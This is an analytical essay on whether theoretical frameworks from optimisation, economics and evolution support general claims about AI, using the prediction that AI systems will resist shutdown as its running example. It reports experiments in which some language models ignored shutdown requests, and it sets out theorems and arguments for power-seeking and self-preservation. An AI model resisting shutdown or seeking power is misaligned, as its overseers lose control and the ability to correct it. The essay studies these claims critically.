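# Can a single theoretical framework justify general claims about AI systems?

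## What a framework argument is and how strong its conclusion can be

Many of the broadest predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) come from theory, and people often made them before the systems existed. Some researchers conclude from the mathematics of optimisation that capable AI systems will seek power. Others conclude from evolutionary theory that selfish systems will spread, or from economics that incentives will decide which systems companies build and how those systems act. Each field supplies a framework, a set of concepts and assumptions from which researchers derive general results. They usually build a model, a simplified and often mathematical description of a situation, and work out what follows from what they take as given, for instance that an agent has fixed goals. A framework argument is an argument whose conclusion about AI systems rests mainly on the results of one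 framework.

Framework arguments vary a good deal in quality, and people who accept the same theorem can still disagree about what it implies for actual machines. The three frameworks are easier to compare because they all predict that AI systems will try to stay in operation.

### Three frameworks and one prediction

Optimisation theory studies how to choose whatever scores highest on some measure. In the version that AI researchers use most, an agent moves between states of the world by acting, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the given reward. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016)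 argues for the survival part with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play after somebody turns it off, so it should try to stop people from turning it off. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being chess. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have many different destinations but nearly all need to refuel.

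Economists use the principal-agent model to study how incentives affect an agent whose work a principal depends on but cannot fully observe. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies the model to a personal AI assistant that keeps the same memory and accounts for months. Suppose that honest effort brings the assistant a payoff of 6 in every period, while slacking brings 10 once and nothing afterwards. If each later period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, honest effort is worth 6/(1 − δ), which reaches 10 only when δ is at least 0.4. An assistant that cares enough about the future to work honestly therefore has something to lose when its owner shuts it down. Su describes this as a general safety problem, in which a mechanism that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it.

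In its minimal form, natural selection requires only that variants differ, that some leave more copies than others and that offspring resemble their parents (the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions). The variants that leave more copies then become more common. An AI system's fitness, the rate at which people copy or keep it, depends largely on how much computing power they give it and how much they use it. The argument is that systems that are hard to remove stay in service longer, so later populations contain more of them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines agents that work their way into power grids, financial systems or their users' personal lives, where switching them off becomes awkward.

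These arguments reach the same stated conclusion, but they concern different things. Omohundro's is about a single agent with a goal, and Su's is about the relation between an agent and whoever pays and oversees it. The evolutionary argument does not require an agent that wants anything. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems whose behaviour helps them replicate can become more prevalent without any intention to reproduce. Evidence that AI systems lack stable goals would therefore seriously weaken Omohundro's argument but hardly affect the evolutionary one.

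### What counts as an AI system

A chess engine is an AI system that optimises about as purely as any machine does. It has an explicit score for board positions and searches for moves that raise it. But its only actions are chess moves, and it has no representation of the computer it runs on, so it never does anything to stop a user from closing the program. Omohundro's robot must have a representation of the fact that people can switch it off, and it must be able to act to prevent it.

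The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such specialised systems from general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the usual stages of building a general-purpose system. Developers first pretrain a very large neural network to predict the next word in a body of text. They then fine-tune it with further training. In one common method, the model learns to choose outputs that human evaluators are predicted to score highly, and in another, it learns to choose outputs that fit a written set of principles. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards that they specify, for example for solving a programming task correctly. This reward is a signal that changes the network during training. Whether the finished system goes on to pursue reward is a separate question,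 which is left out of many arguments.

The resulting system answers questions but does not do much by itself. It becomes an agent when developers place it inside a program that gives it an objective, carries out the steps it proposes and reports the results back to it. Developers can also run many agents together. Lo and Zhao cite a statement by OpenAI that in September 2026 it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow.

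It is not obvious what "the system" is in that case. If one of the 10,000 copies stops, the rest continue with little harm to the goal, so the chess-robot argument gives a single copy little reason to keep running, though it might give the whole team one. An evolutionary model would instead treat the lineage as the thing that persists, meaning the line of models that share weights and descend from one another. A general claim about AI systems has to hold for copies, teams and lineages, or be explicitly limited to some of them.

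### Four strengths of claim

"AI systems will resist shutdown" could mean that every system will resist or that some systems lean slightly toward resisting. The conclusions of framework arguments come in four strengths.

| Strength | The shutdown claim in this form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every AI system will resist shutdown. | A single system that does not |
| Default | Most AI systems will resist shutdown unless somebody prevents it. | Many systems that accept shutdown although nobody trained them to |
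| Conditional | Any AI system that meets condition C will resist shutdown. | A system that meets C and accepts shutdown |
| Tendency | Something pushes AI systems towards resisting shutdown, by an unknown amount. | Evidence that there is no push, or that it runs the other way |

Writers switch between these forms, sometimes within a few lines. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, makes a universal claim that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". The next sentence of the abstract describes them as tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted", which is a default claim and much easier to defend. Taken literally, the universal claim is false of the chess engine. It also fits poorly with recent tests of language models. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested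 seven current models on them, 63,000 times in all. In the sessions from real software developers, four of the seven models complied every time. A weaker universal claim does hold in this sample, since each of the seven carried on working at least once somewhere in the tests. A defender of the original wording can reply that none of these models is advanced enough, but then "sufficiently advanced" needs a definition that does not depend on the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

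The meaning of a default claim depends on what "most" refers to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise. He represents ignorance of an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and generates it randomly so that no outcome is favoured in advance. A convergent goal is one that an agent with random final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. This is a count over possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random, so behaviour that suits most possible goals could still be rare among the systems they build. Other writers count plans, and claim that most plans that would achieve some very hard task are dangerous. Alexander Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, objects in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that both counts rest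 on an assumption about how an AI system selects what to do.

A theorem typically establishes a conditional claim. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting certain innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). A chess engine is not a counterexample, because it has no preferences about the button. The theorem avoids such counterexamples by covering only agents that meet its conditions, and it leaves open how many real systems do.

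The weakest of the four is a tendency. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality alone would bias an agent with randomly selected desires towards certain kinds of choice, including choices that leave less to chance. Such a bias can be real without ever settling a decision. Tarsney similarly concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because without information about an agent's goals we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power.

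Some arguments show only that a behavior is possible. The forum post *Incentives and Selection* makes this criticism of much discussion of AI threats, and asks for reasons to think that the behavior would be profitable for the system or that training would select for it.

### From the model to the world

To turn a theoretical result into a claim about actual AI systems, one has to establish four things:

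1. The result holds inside the model.
2. Real systems meet the model's assumptions.
3. The effect is large enough to matter.
4. Nothing else cancels it.

The steps correspond roughly to the strengths of claim. Step 1 alone supports a conditional claim, with the model's assumptions as condition C. Adding step 2 supports a claim about a tendency in real systems, and a default claim needs steps 3 and 4 as well. A universal claim needs all four steps for every system, which is why nobody has a well-supported one.

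Step 1 is proof or calculation, and framework arguments are usually strongest here. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is an example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks.) In its model, humans may shut the agent down with some probability, and the agent can be sure of avoiding this only by confronting them, which incurs a penalty. For almost all reward functions, the optimal strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown. The paper then claims that a sufficiently advanced misaligned AGI would probably seek power in more complex and realistic settings too. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the model, because the agent there has hardly any other options and no aversion to gaining power at human expense.

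Step 2 is the bridging assumption, the claim that real AI systems satisfy the assumptions under which the result was derived. It matters most for what the economist Dani Rodrik calls critical assumptions, those that would change the conclusion if made more realistic. Tarsney explicitly assumes that the agent is an expected utility maximiser, which acts as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. He calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the common argument that enough optimisation will produce such agents. Hadfield and Koh warn against simply relabelling the humans in economic models as AI agents. They write that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what the agents are optimising.

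Bridging assumptions can sometimes be tested directly. Su tested the assumption that a language model responds to the promise of a reward. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With everything else unchanged, the model solved 86.7% of 60 tasks with this message and 90.0% without it, a gap that chance easily explains. Most of the tasks were so easy that the model had little room to improve, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, anyone who wants to apply results about employees to language models will have to find an incentive the models respond to, and a sentence about bonuses does not seem to be one.

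Theory rarely helps much with step 3. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models failed to comply with 0.8% of shutdown requests on one set of programming tasks and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model reached 11.7%. When the researchers removed the means of checking that a request came from an authorised operator, that model's rate rose to 47.5%, and another's rose from 0% to 23%. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), three of thirteen models kept working past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. No framework predicted any of these numbers. They also don't cleanly measure a drive to survive, because models that carried on often explained that the request looked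 suspicious or that the task came first.

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are often made together: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Theorems about what is useful address the first claim, but arguments for catastrophe depend on the third.

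Step 4 fails when something else outweighs the incentive. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals may be in the same position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists more mundane reasons why continued operation might have no value for a system: its task may be finished, or another system may take over. Even a system that prefers to continue must also have some way to affect the interruption.

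The same evolutionary reasoning can support Hendrycks's conclusion under some conditions and an opposite one under others. In Lo and Zhao's model, copies of one AI lineage tend to fail together because they share weights and infrastructure, and humans choose which lineages to restore afterwards. If humans favour those that have helped them, natural selection can favour helpful lineages even though helping slows their growth in normal times. The advantage disappears if humans are bad at telling which systems helped, or if the systems learn to recover without human help.

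Researchers disagree about how far theory alone can justify general claims about AI systems. Some think one framework can be enough if it is deep enough, because a sound argument about what any capable system must be like does not need the details of particular machines. Others think a framework supports only if-then claims, and that somebody has to check the "if" for each kind of system. A third group trusts a general conclusion only when several frameworks with different simplifications reach it. A fourth would measure how AI systems behave before theorising about them.

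## The view that one deep framework can be enough

People who think that one framework can be enough often take physics as their model. Suppose an inventor presents a box of wheels and magnets that will supposedly drive a water pump forever without any energy input. A physicist can reject the design without finding the specific flaw, because no machine creates energy, however its parts are arranged. On this view, we could similarly use a general fact about optimisation or selection to draw conclusions about every capable AI system, including systems that nobody has built yet.

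### Ruling things out and predicting what happens

Conservation of energy rules out one outcome for the box, which might still seize up at once or spin for an hour. Thermodynamics also limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. An engine that draws heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can convert at most half (1 − 300/600). An actual engine might convert 35% or 5%, and an engineer needs to know about friction, fuel and the shape of the cylinders to predict which.

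Even ruling out perpetual motion depends on a fact about the particular box, that nothing feeds energy into it. If the pump kept running for a year, most physicists would look for a hidden battery before they gave up conservation of energy. That is reasonable, because the law has survived a vast number of tests and somebody can open the box and look. The law implies that the box will stop or that it has a power source.

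Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that expected utility theory constrains capable minds in a similar way. He uses the word consequentialism for choosing actions for their predicted results, and sometimes describes it more simply as navigating a path through time. Expected utility theory, which describes the kind of agent Tarsney assumes, is the quantitative version of this idea. Yudkowsky relies partly on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent violating the theory can lose money for nothing.

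The argument for applying this to AI is roughly that hard problems, such as inventing a new field of engineering, have few solutions among an enormous number of possible plans, so a system that reliably finds the solutions must in some way track where its actions lead and select among them. On this view, the pattern is simple, so it carries over to problems unlike the ones that produced it. Evolution shaped human minds for life on the savanna, and the same kind of mind later took people to the Moon. In his first discussion of the question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that people prove theorems with mental machinery they also use to make handaxes and deal with each other. A machine that learns to solve hard technical problems could therefore turn out to be good at getting around its operators, even if nobody trained it for that.

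Yudkowsky's 2021 claim was weaker in one respect than a law that no system can do the hardest work without being a consequentialist. His benchmark for a powerful AI was making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, and he expected a dangerous system to manage it first. He allowed that a safer method might exist and that people would find it too late. This is a prediction about the order of inventions, which depends on engineering and on what companies try, so a limit like conservation of energy could not establish it.

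The biologist Richard Dawkins made a comparably general claim for selection in his 1983 essay *Universal Darwinism*. He argued that natural selection is the only known process that could in principle produce complex adaptations, so biologists should expect it to explain life on any planet that has life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which treats selection as an algorithm, a procedure that gives the same result whatever material it runs on. Part of this is close to a logical truth, since it is hard to describe a world in which Lewontin's three conditions hold and, other things being equal, the change does not follow.

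That certainty doesn't extend to which variants leave more copies. A population of AI systems could meet every condition while users mostly copied the obedient ones. The general statement about selection is nearly as certain as arithmetic because it leaves out the facts that determine whether selfish systems spread. Ngo makes a related point about human culture. He accepts that culture changes in a way that resembles evolution, but he regards "evolution" there as closer to a suggestive metaphor than to a truth that would still hold if AI systems shaped culture.

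### The 2021 exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In their second conversation, also in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their time discussing how anybody could know that a framework is deep enough to support conclusions about unfamiliar systems.

Ngo began by pointing out that Yudkowsky's early writing, including his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, had emphasised AI systems that improve their own design, but AI had then become much more capable by a different route. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been right about its own subject and that other things had happened first. Ngo answered that anybody who uses such an argument to predict the future also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. If that assumption is false, the prediction fails even if the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such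 assumptions explicitly. The concession is important because no result derived within a framework can show that nothing outside it will matter more.

Ngo then asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. People tend to overrate elegant theories that fit the data they already have, he said, and the most reliable protection is to make predictions that could turn out false. Yudkowsky answered that a very general theory seldom yields predictions that are both correct and surprising, because people already expect the correct ones from common sense. For example, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for ways around regulations that stop them from making money. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Nobody finds that prediction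 impressive, he said, but if minds had not evolved, creatures could just as easily have wanted above all to roll down hills.

Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. If developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will usually, and roughly, weight outcomes by value and plans by likelihood, then multiply the two to decide how to use its resources. Ngo repeated that he had asked for *successful* predictions. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, so people had to reason from what they already knew about those two or rely on some unstated theory. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that the theory had produced no successful predictions about them.

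Yudkowsky and Ngo then turned to probability theory, which both regarded as deep. Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction anyone had made with it. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, the result that sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, including the ones for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be too easy and an invalid way to win the point.

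He explained in a later comment that Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the physical world, which earned trust when astronomers used it to find Neptune, while probability theory is more like calculus. Nobody would ask Newton to prove the worth of calculus by showing a valuable object it had produced. For him, the sensible question is how we know that a particular thing in the world is close to the abstraction. This is a good answer to the demand for surprising predictions, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the bridging assumption. Someone who predicts that a litre of alcohol mixed with a litre of water will make two litres has the arithmetic right but is wrong about the liquids, because their volumes don't simply add and the mixture comes to less than two litres.

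Ngo replied that he first wanted to know whether consequentialism is precise enough to have applications at all. Expected utility theory is well defined in limited artificial settings, and people extend it to large neural networks by intuition. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo had no way to check the derivation, much as if the investor George Soros had told him that it followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. Advance predictions would help because a person with only a metaphor could not reliably make them.

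Some readers of the transcript thought Yudkowsky had given up the algorithms too easily, since reinforcement learning is practically an engineering implementation of expected utility theory. Many of its methods use the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a state to equal the reward available there plus the expected value of the best state the agent can reach next. A program can start with arbitrary values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation, and end up with an optimal policy. DeepMind used methods of this kind to train programs to play Atari games. Ngo found the example helpful and said he would have to think more before forming a strong opinion. The success of these methods shows that the theory is a good recipe for building agents, but in those cases a designer imposed the equation. The argument about capable AI in general requires that systems come to satisfy something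 like it on their own, for example after training to predict text.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected for a different reason. He thought the defenders gave no way to show that the theory was wrong. He was responding to John Wentworth, who shares much of Yudkowsky's confidence in such theories and had worked out a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium constantly turns some substances into others. If it doesn't waste resources, there should be some way to assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Wentworth expected occasional exceptions, each of which would lead biologists to a useful function they had overlooked. To Shimi, this sounded as if the theory would survive whatever the biologists found. Wentworth replied that if they examined an exception and found no hidden function, this would count heavily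 against the theory.

That answers Shimi as far as bacteria are concerned. Like the physicist's search for a hidden battery, this approach is legitimate as long as people agree beforehand on what would count as finding nothing. Wentworth knew of no experiments that had tested his prediction, and nobody in the discussion described an equivalent test for AI systems. Shimi's broader point was that a true theory can still be the wrong tool for a new subject, so its users have to justify extending it. One defender responded that critics should have to name a specific difference between AI and the familiar cases and show that it undermines the conclusion. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, and he was right, because the same rule would oblige us to accept deep theories linking advanced AI with capitalism, or with symbolic logic, until somebody refuted them.

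Yudkowsky returned to the complaint about falsifiability in a later dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. One character believes that a company is a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with money from later ones, but admits he can't say whether it will collapse within two years. The company's spokesman calls this belief unfalsifiable because another on-time payment would not refute it. The spokesman is wrong, because a theory can predict how things end without predicting when. But an investor can check the crucial premise by asking an auditor whether the company earns anything. The corresponding premise about AI is that a given system is a consequentialist in the relevant sense, and the 2021 exchange ended without an agreed way to check it.

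Yudkowsky did not explain how we would know that trained neural networks are close to his abstraction, and Ngo did not describe a specific way capable systems might depart from it. Ngo acknowledged this and said making such a theory precise enough to be wrong is usually the hardest part. Yudkowsky also claimed less certainty than the perpetual-motion comparison suggests. If this were thermodynamics, he said, there would be no debate, and he would just tell people they couldn't build the machine. As it was, he proceeded on his best guess and watched for surprises. When Ngo asked how likely such a surprise was to save humanity, Yudkowsky said below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

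### A theorem about every sufficiently competent agent

A framework result is better supported when it starts from something that people can measure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (titled *General agents need world models* in the conference version). Their theorem limits a proposal that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991, that the world is its own best model and so intelligent behaviour could emerge without any internal picture of the environment.

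*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of transition probabilities, which are the chances that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

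The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state next, or to reach it eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth *n* is the number of goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that a repair would fail against the chance of finding an engineer.

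The competence condition is that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least (1 − *f*) times as often as the best possible agent. If *f* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often. The condition does not require consistent preferences or any particular architecture or training. An observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities from the policy of any agent that meets the condition.

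The reconstruction works like offering bets on a biased coin to someone who knows the bias. You ask the person to choose between "at most *r* heads in 100 tosses" and "more than *r* heads", and raise *r* one step at a time. If the coin lands heads 30% of the time, the person will switch to the first bet when *r* reaches 30, so you learn the bias without tossing the coin. In the proof, a toss is an attempt at one transition. The agent has to return to a state repeatedly and take the same action there, with the goal of reaching a given next state either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one alternative, so the observer learns the transition's probability from the value of *r* at which the first move changes.

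An agent that falls short of the best possible may switch somewhat too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth *n* | Shortfall *f* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 24 percentage points |
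| 101 | 10% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 101 | 90% | 22 percentage points |
| 901 | 90% | 7.5 percentage points |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore encode an accurate model, if it does so on long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, so a competent agent may model unlikely accidents very poorly. If a transition happens once in a thousand attempts, an agent with *n* = 101 and *f* = 10% could misjudge its probability by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the actual value.

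Depth also matters because, as Richens and colleagues prove, an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step while its policy reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Their experiment tested agents that violated the competence condition, trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance was enough in this small environment, but in general some competence condition is necessary. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet one, a different model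 of the environment can be constructed that fits the agent's behaviour equally well.

The theorem's assumptions matter too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The agent's shortfall from the best possible result must now stay below one half, because tossing a coin between the two alternatives would already achieve half of that result. Oddly, the extension holds even where every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy for the test goals there is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random, which works because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent needs no model of the underlying world if its goals concern only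 what it observes.

Despite these limits, the theorem is a better example of a general claim about AI than anything in the 2021 exchange. Testers can check its condition on the agent from outside by setting tasks and counting successes. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a goal can't be more than 10% short of the best possible success rate. Testers don't have to try every goal, because the proof uses only *n* of them for each transition. Yudkowsky's argument also starts from something observable, an agent solving many novel problems, but he had no proof that consequentialism follows. Thornley's shutdown theorem has a proof, but it starts from conditions on an agent's preferences, which are much harder to observe than success at a task.

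Older results that look similar prove less. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues remark that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts purely at random. The "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, a certain kind of controller follows a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state, though cyberneticists often cite it as proof that whatever controls a system must be a model of it.

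Researchers are already building on the new theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that simulate the environments language agents work in, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That summary is fair for agents and environments that meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not settle whether developers should train a separate world model, because an agent that meets the competence condition already encodes one.

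The theorem also does not show what an agent wants. Planning takes a goal and a model of the world and produces a policy. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model from a policy and a known goal, so the tester supplies the goal. They add that their proof does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Two agents could meet the theorem's condition equally well and use what they know for opposite purposes. The theorem does not directly support the prediction that AI systems will resist shutdown, either. To resist, Omohundro's chess robot has to know that people can switch it off. The theorem does not show that a competent agent must know this, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true of an agent that people can switch off for good.

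## The view that a framework supports only if-then claims

On the if-then view, every result from a framework has limits like those of the world-model theorem, and someone has to check in each new case whether the result's condition holds. The economist Dani Rodrik has developed this position in detail for his own field.

### A model, not the model

Rodrik (2015), in *Economics Rules*, complains that economists too often behave as if they were looking for one model that works always and everywhere. In his view, economics advances by adding models to a collection, whereas physics replaces one theory with the next. Economists keep the old models because one that fails here and now may work elsewhere or later. His *Second thoughts on economics rules* gives the example of Keynesian models, which economists turned away from because the models coped badly with the supply shocks of the 1970s. The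 same models became useful again after the financial crisis of 2008, when the main problem was weak demand.

Choosing a model requires checking its critical assumptions, those whose realism affects the conclusion. The textbook model of a competitive market assumes many firms, none of which can influence the price. A few firms sell most cigarettes, but a cigarette tax raises the price whether there are few firms or many, so the assumption of many firms is not critical to that conclusion. It does matter for predicting the effect of a price cap. In a competitive market a cap causes shortages, but sellers who have been holding back output to keep the price high may respond to a moderate cap by selling more.

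### One assumption about employers

Rodrik's best-known example is whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Autor (2025), in *Introduction and a First Application*, a lecture for economics students at MIT, sets out the employer's side of the problem. A firm that wants the highest profit keeps hiring until

*p* · *f*′(*l*) = *w*(*l*) + *w*′(*l*) · *l*

where *l* is the number of workers, *f*(*l*) is what they produce, *p* is the price of the product and *w*(*l*) is the wage that attracts *l* workers. The left side is the revenue from one more worker. The right side is that worker's wage plus the raise that the firm must then give everybody else. The competitive model assumes that a firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, so the raise is zero. A monopsonist, an employer that dominates hiring in its area, has to pay more to attract more people.

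Suppose the *l*th worker hired adds 22 − 0.1*l* dollars an hour to revenue. One employer can hire as many workers as it wants at $10 an hour. Another is the only employer in town and must offer 4 + 0.1*l* dollars an hour to attract *l* workers.

| Minimum wage | Workers at the competitive employer | Workers at the only employer in town |
|---|---|---|
| None (both pay $10) | 120 | 60 |
| $12 | 100 | 80 |
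| $13 | 90 | 90 |
| $16 | 60 | 60 |
| $17 | 50 | 50 |

Without a minimum wage, the only employer in town stops at 60 workers. To hire a 61st, it would have to pay that worker $10.10 and each of the other 60 ten cents more, a total of $16.10, for only $15.90 in extra revenue. With a $12 minimum wage, an extra worker costs just $12, so the firm hires all 80 people who will work for that. The two models make the same assumptions about productivity and profit. They differ only in whether employers compete for workers, and for modest increases in the minimum wage, that difference reverses the predicted effect on employment.

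In a 2014 lecture, *What Kind of (Social) Science Is Economics?*, Rodrik lists four ways to find out which model fits a setting:

- Check the critical assumptions. How many employers are there, how large are they, and can new ones enter easily?
- Check the mechanism. Do firms set wages and hire in the way the model describes?
- Check the main conclusion. Does employment fall when something outside the market pushes wages up?
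- Check the incidental implications, such as whether firms pass the whole cost increase on to customers.

Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, combined the first check with the third. They used online job advertisements to measure how far a few employers dominated hiring in each American county and occupation, then examined employment in general merchandise stores such as Walmart. A 10% rise in the minimum wage was associated with about 2% fewer jobs in the least concentrated third of markets, almost no change in the middle third, and about 3.5% more jobs in the most concentrated third.

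Checking whether a claim's condition holds is harder than it may seem. *City Size, Monopsony, and the Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* (Jha, Kala and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 indicators of employer power to study the restaurant industry. Job losses from minimum wages were smaller where workers seldom changed jobs, which fits the monopsony model, but concentration among employers did not consistently predict the size of the losses. Some cities look competitive on one kind of indicator and uncompetitive on the other. Economists must therefore decide what counts as evidence of employers' power over wages before they can check for it.

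### Critical for which question?

Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, turned Rodrik's procedure into logic to see whether it would reliably pick out one model. They represent a model as a list of assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, a theoretical base *T* (such as utility maximisation) and rules of derivation *D*. The user's question is a set *R* of inputs paired with outputs, for instance minimum wages paired with levels of employment. An assumption *A*ₖ is critical if replacing it with a more realistic *Â*ₖ gives, for at least one input *i*,

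Ln{*A*₁, …, *Â*ₖ, …, *A*ₙ, *T*, *D*, *i*} ∩ *R* ≠ Ln{*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ, …, *A*ₙ, *T*, *D*, *i*} ∩ *R*

where Ln{…} means everything that follows from the items in the braces. Intersecting with *R* throws away every consequence that the user did not ask about.

So an assumption is critical only for a particular question. If the question is whether people who keep their jobs will earn more, employer power is not critical, because both models imply that they will. Anyone who changes the question has to repeat the checks, including on models they had set aside as equivalent. Similarly, the assumption that an AI agent has a single goal may not matter when the question is whether staying switched on would help it. It becomes critical when the question is whether the agent would act on that, since other goals could outweigh the benefit. Much of Thorstad and Gallow's criticism of arguments about power-seeking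 is of this kind.

Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni also found that the procedure can fail. Rodrik wants candidate models to be plausible and intuitive, but a great many models are, and there may be too little evidence to choose among them. Some assumptions, such as whether time moves in steps or continuously, have no more realistic version, so a modeller can only replace them with others and check whether the result still holds (robustness analysis). Rodrik accepts most of this. He calls choosing a model a craft, and adds that models at least let economists see what they disagree about.

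### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Universities that reward citations, for example, may get more citations without getting better science. Writers on AI often treat this as a general law, which matters because developers train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want.

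*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses when Goodhart's law is true. In its model, the measure equals the true goal plus an error, and optimising means keeping only the candidates that score highest on the measure. The result depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how common extreme values are in each. Extreme values are rare in a normal distribution (the bell curve) and much more common in a power law.

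| True goal | Error in the measure | What happens to the goal under stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps improving, though the measure slowly becomes less informative among top candidates |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It improves, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | It improves, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps improving, and the measure becomes almost perfect |
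| No lower limit | Thicker tail where the goal is worse | It can get worse without limit |

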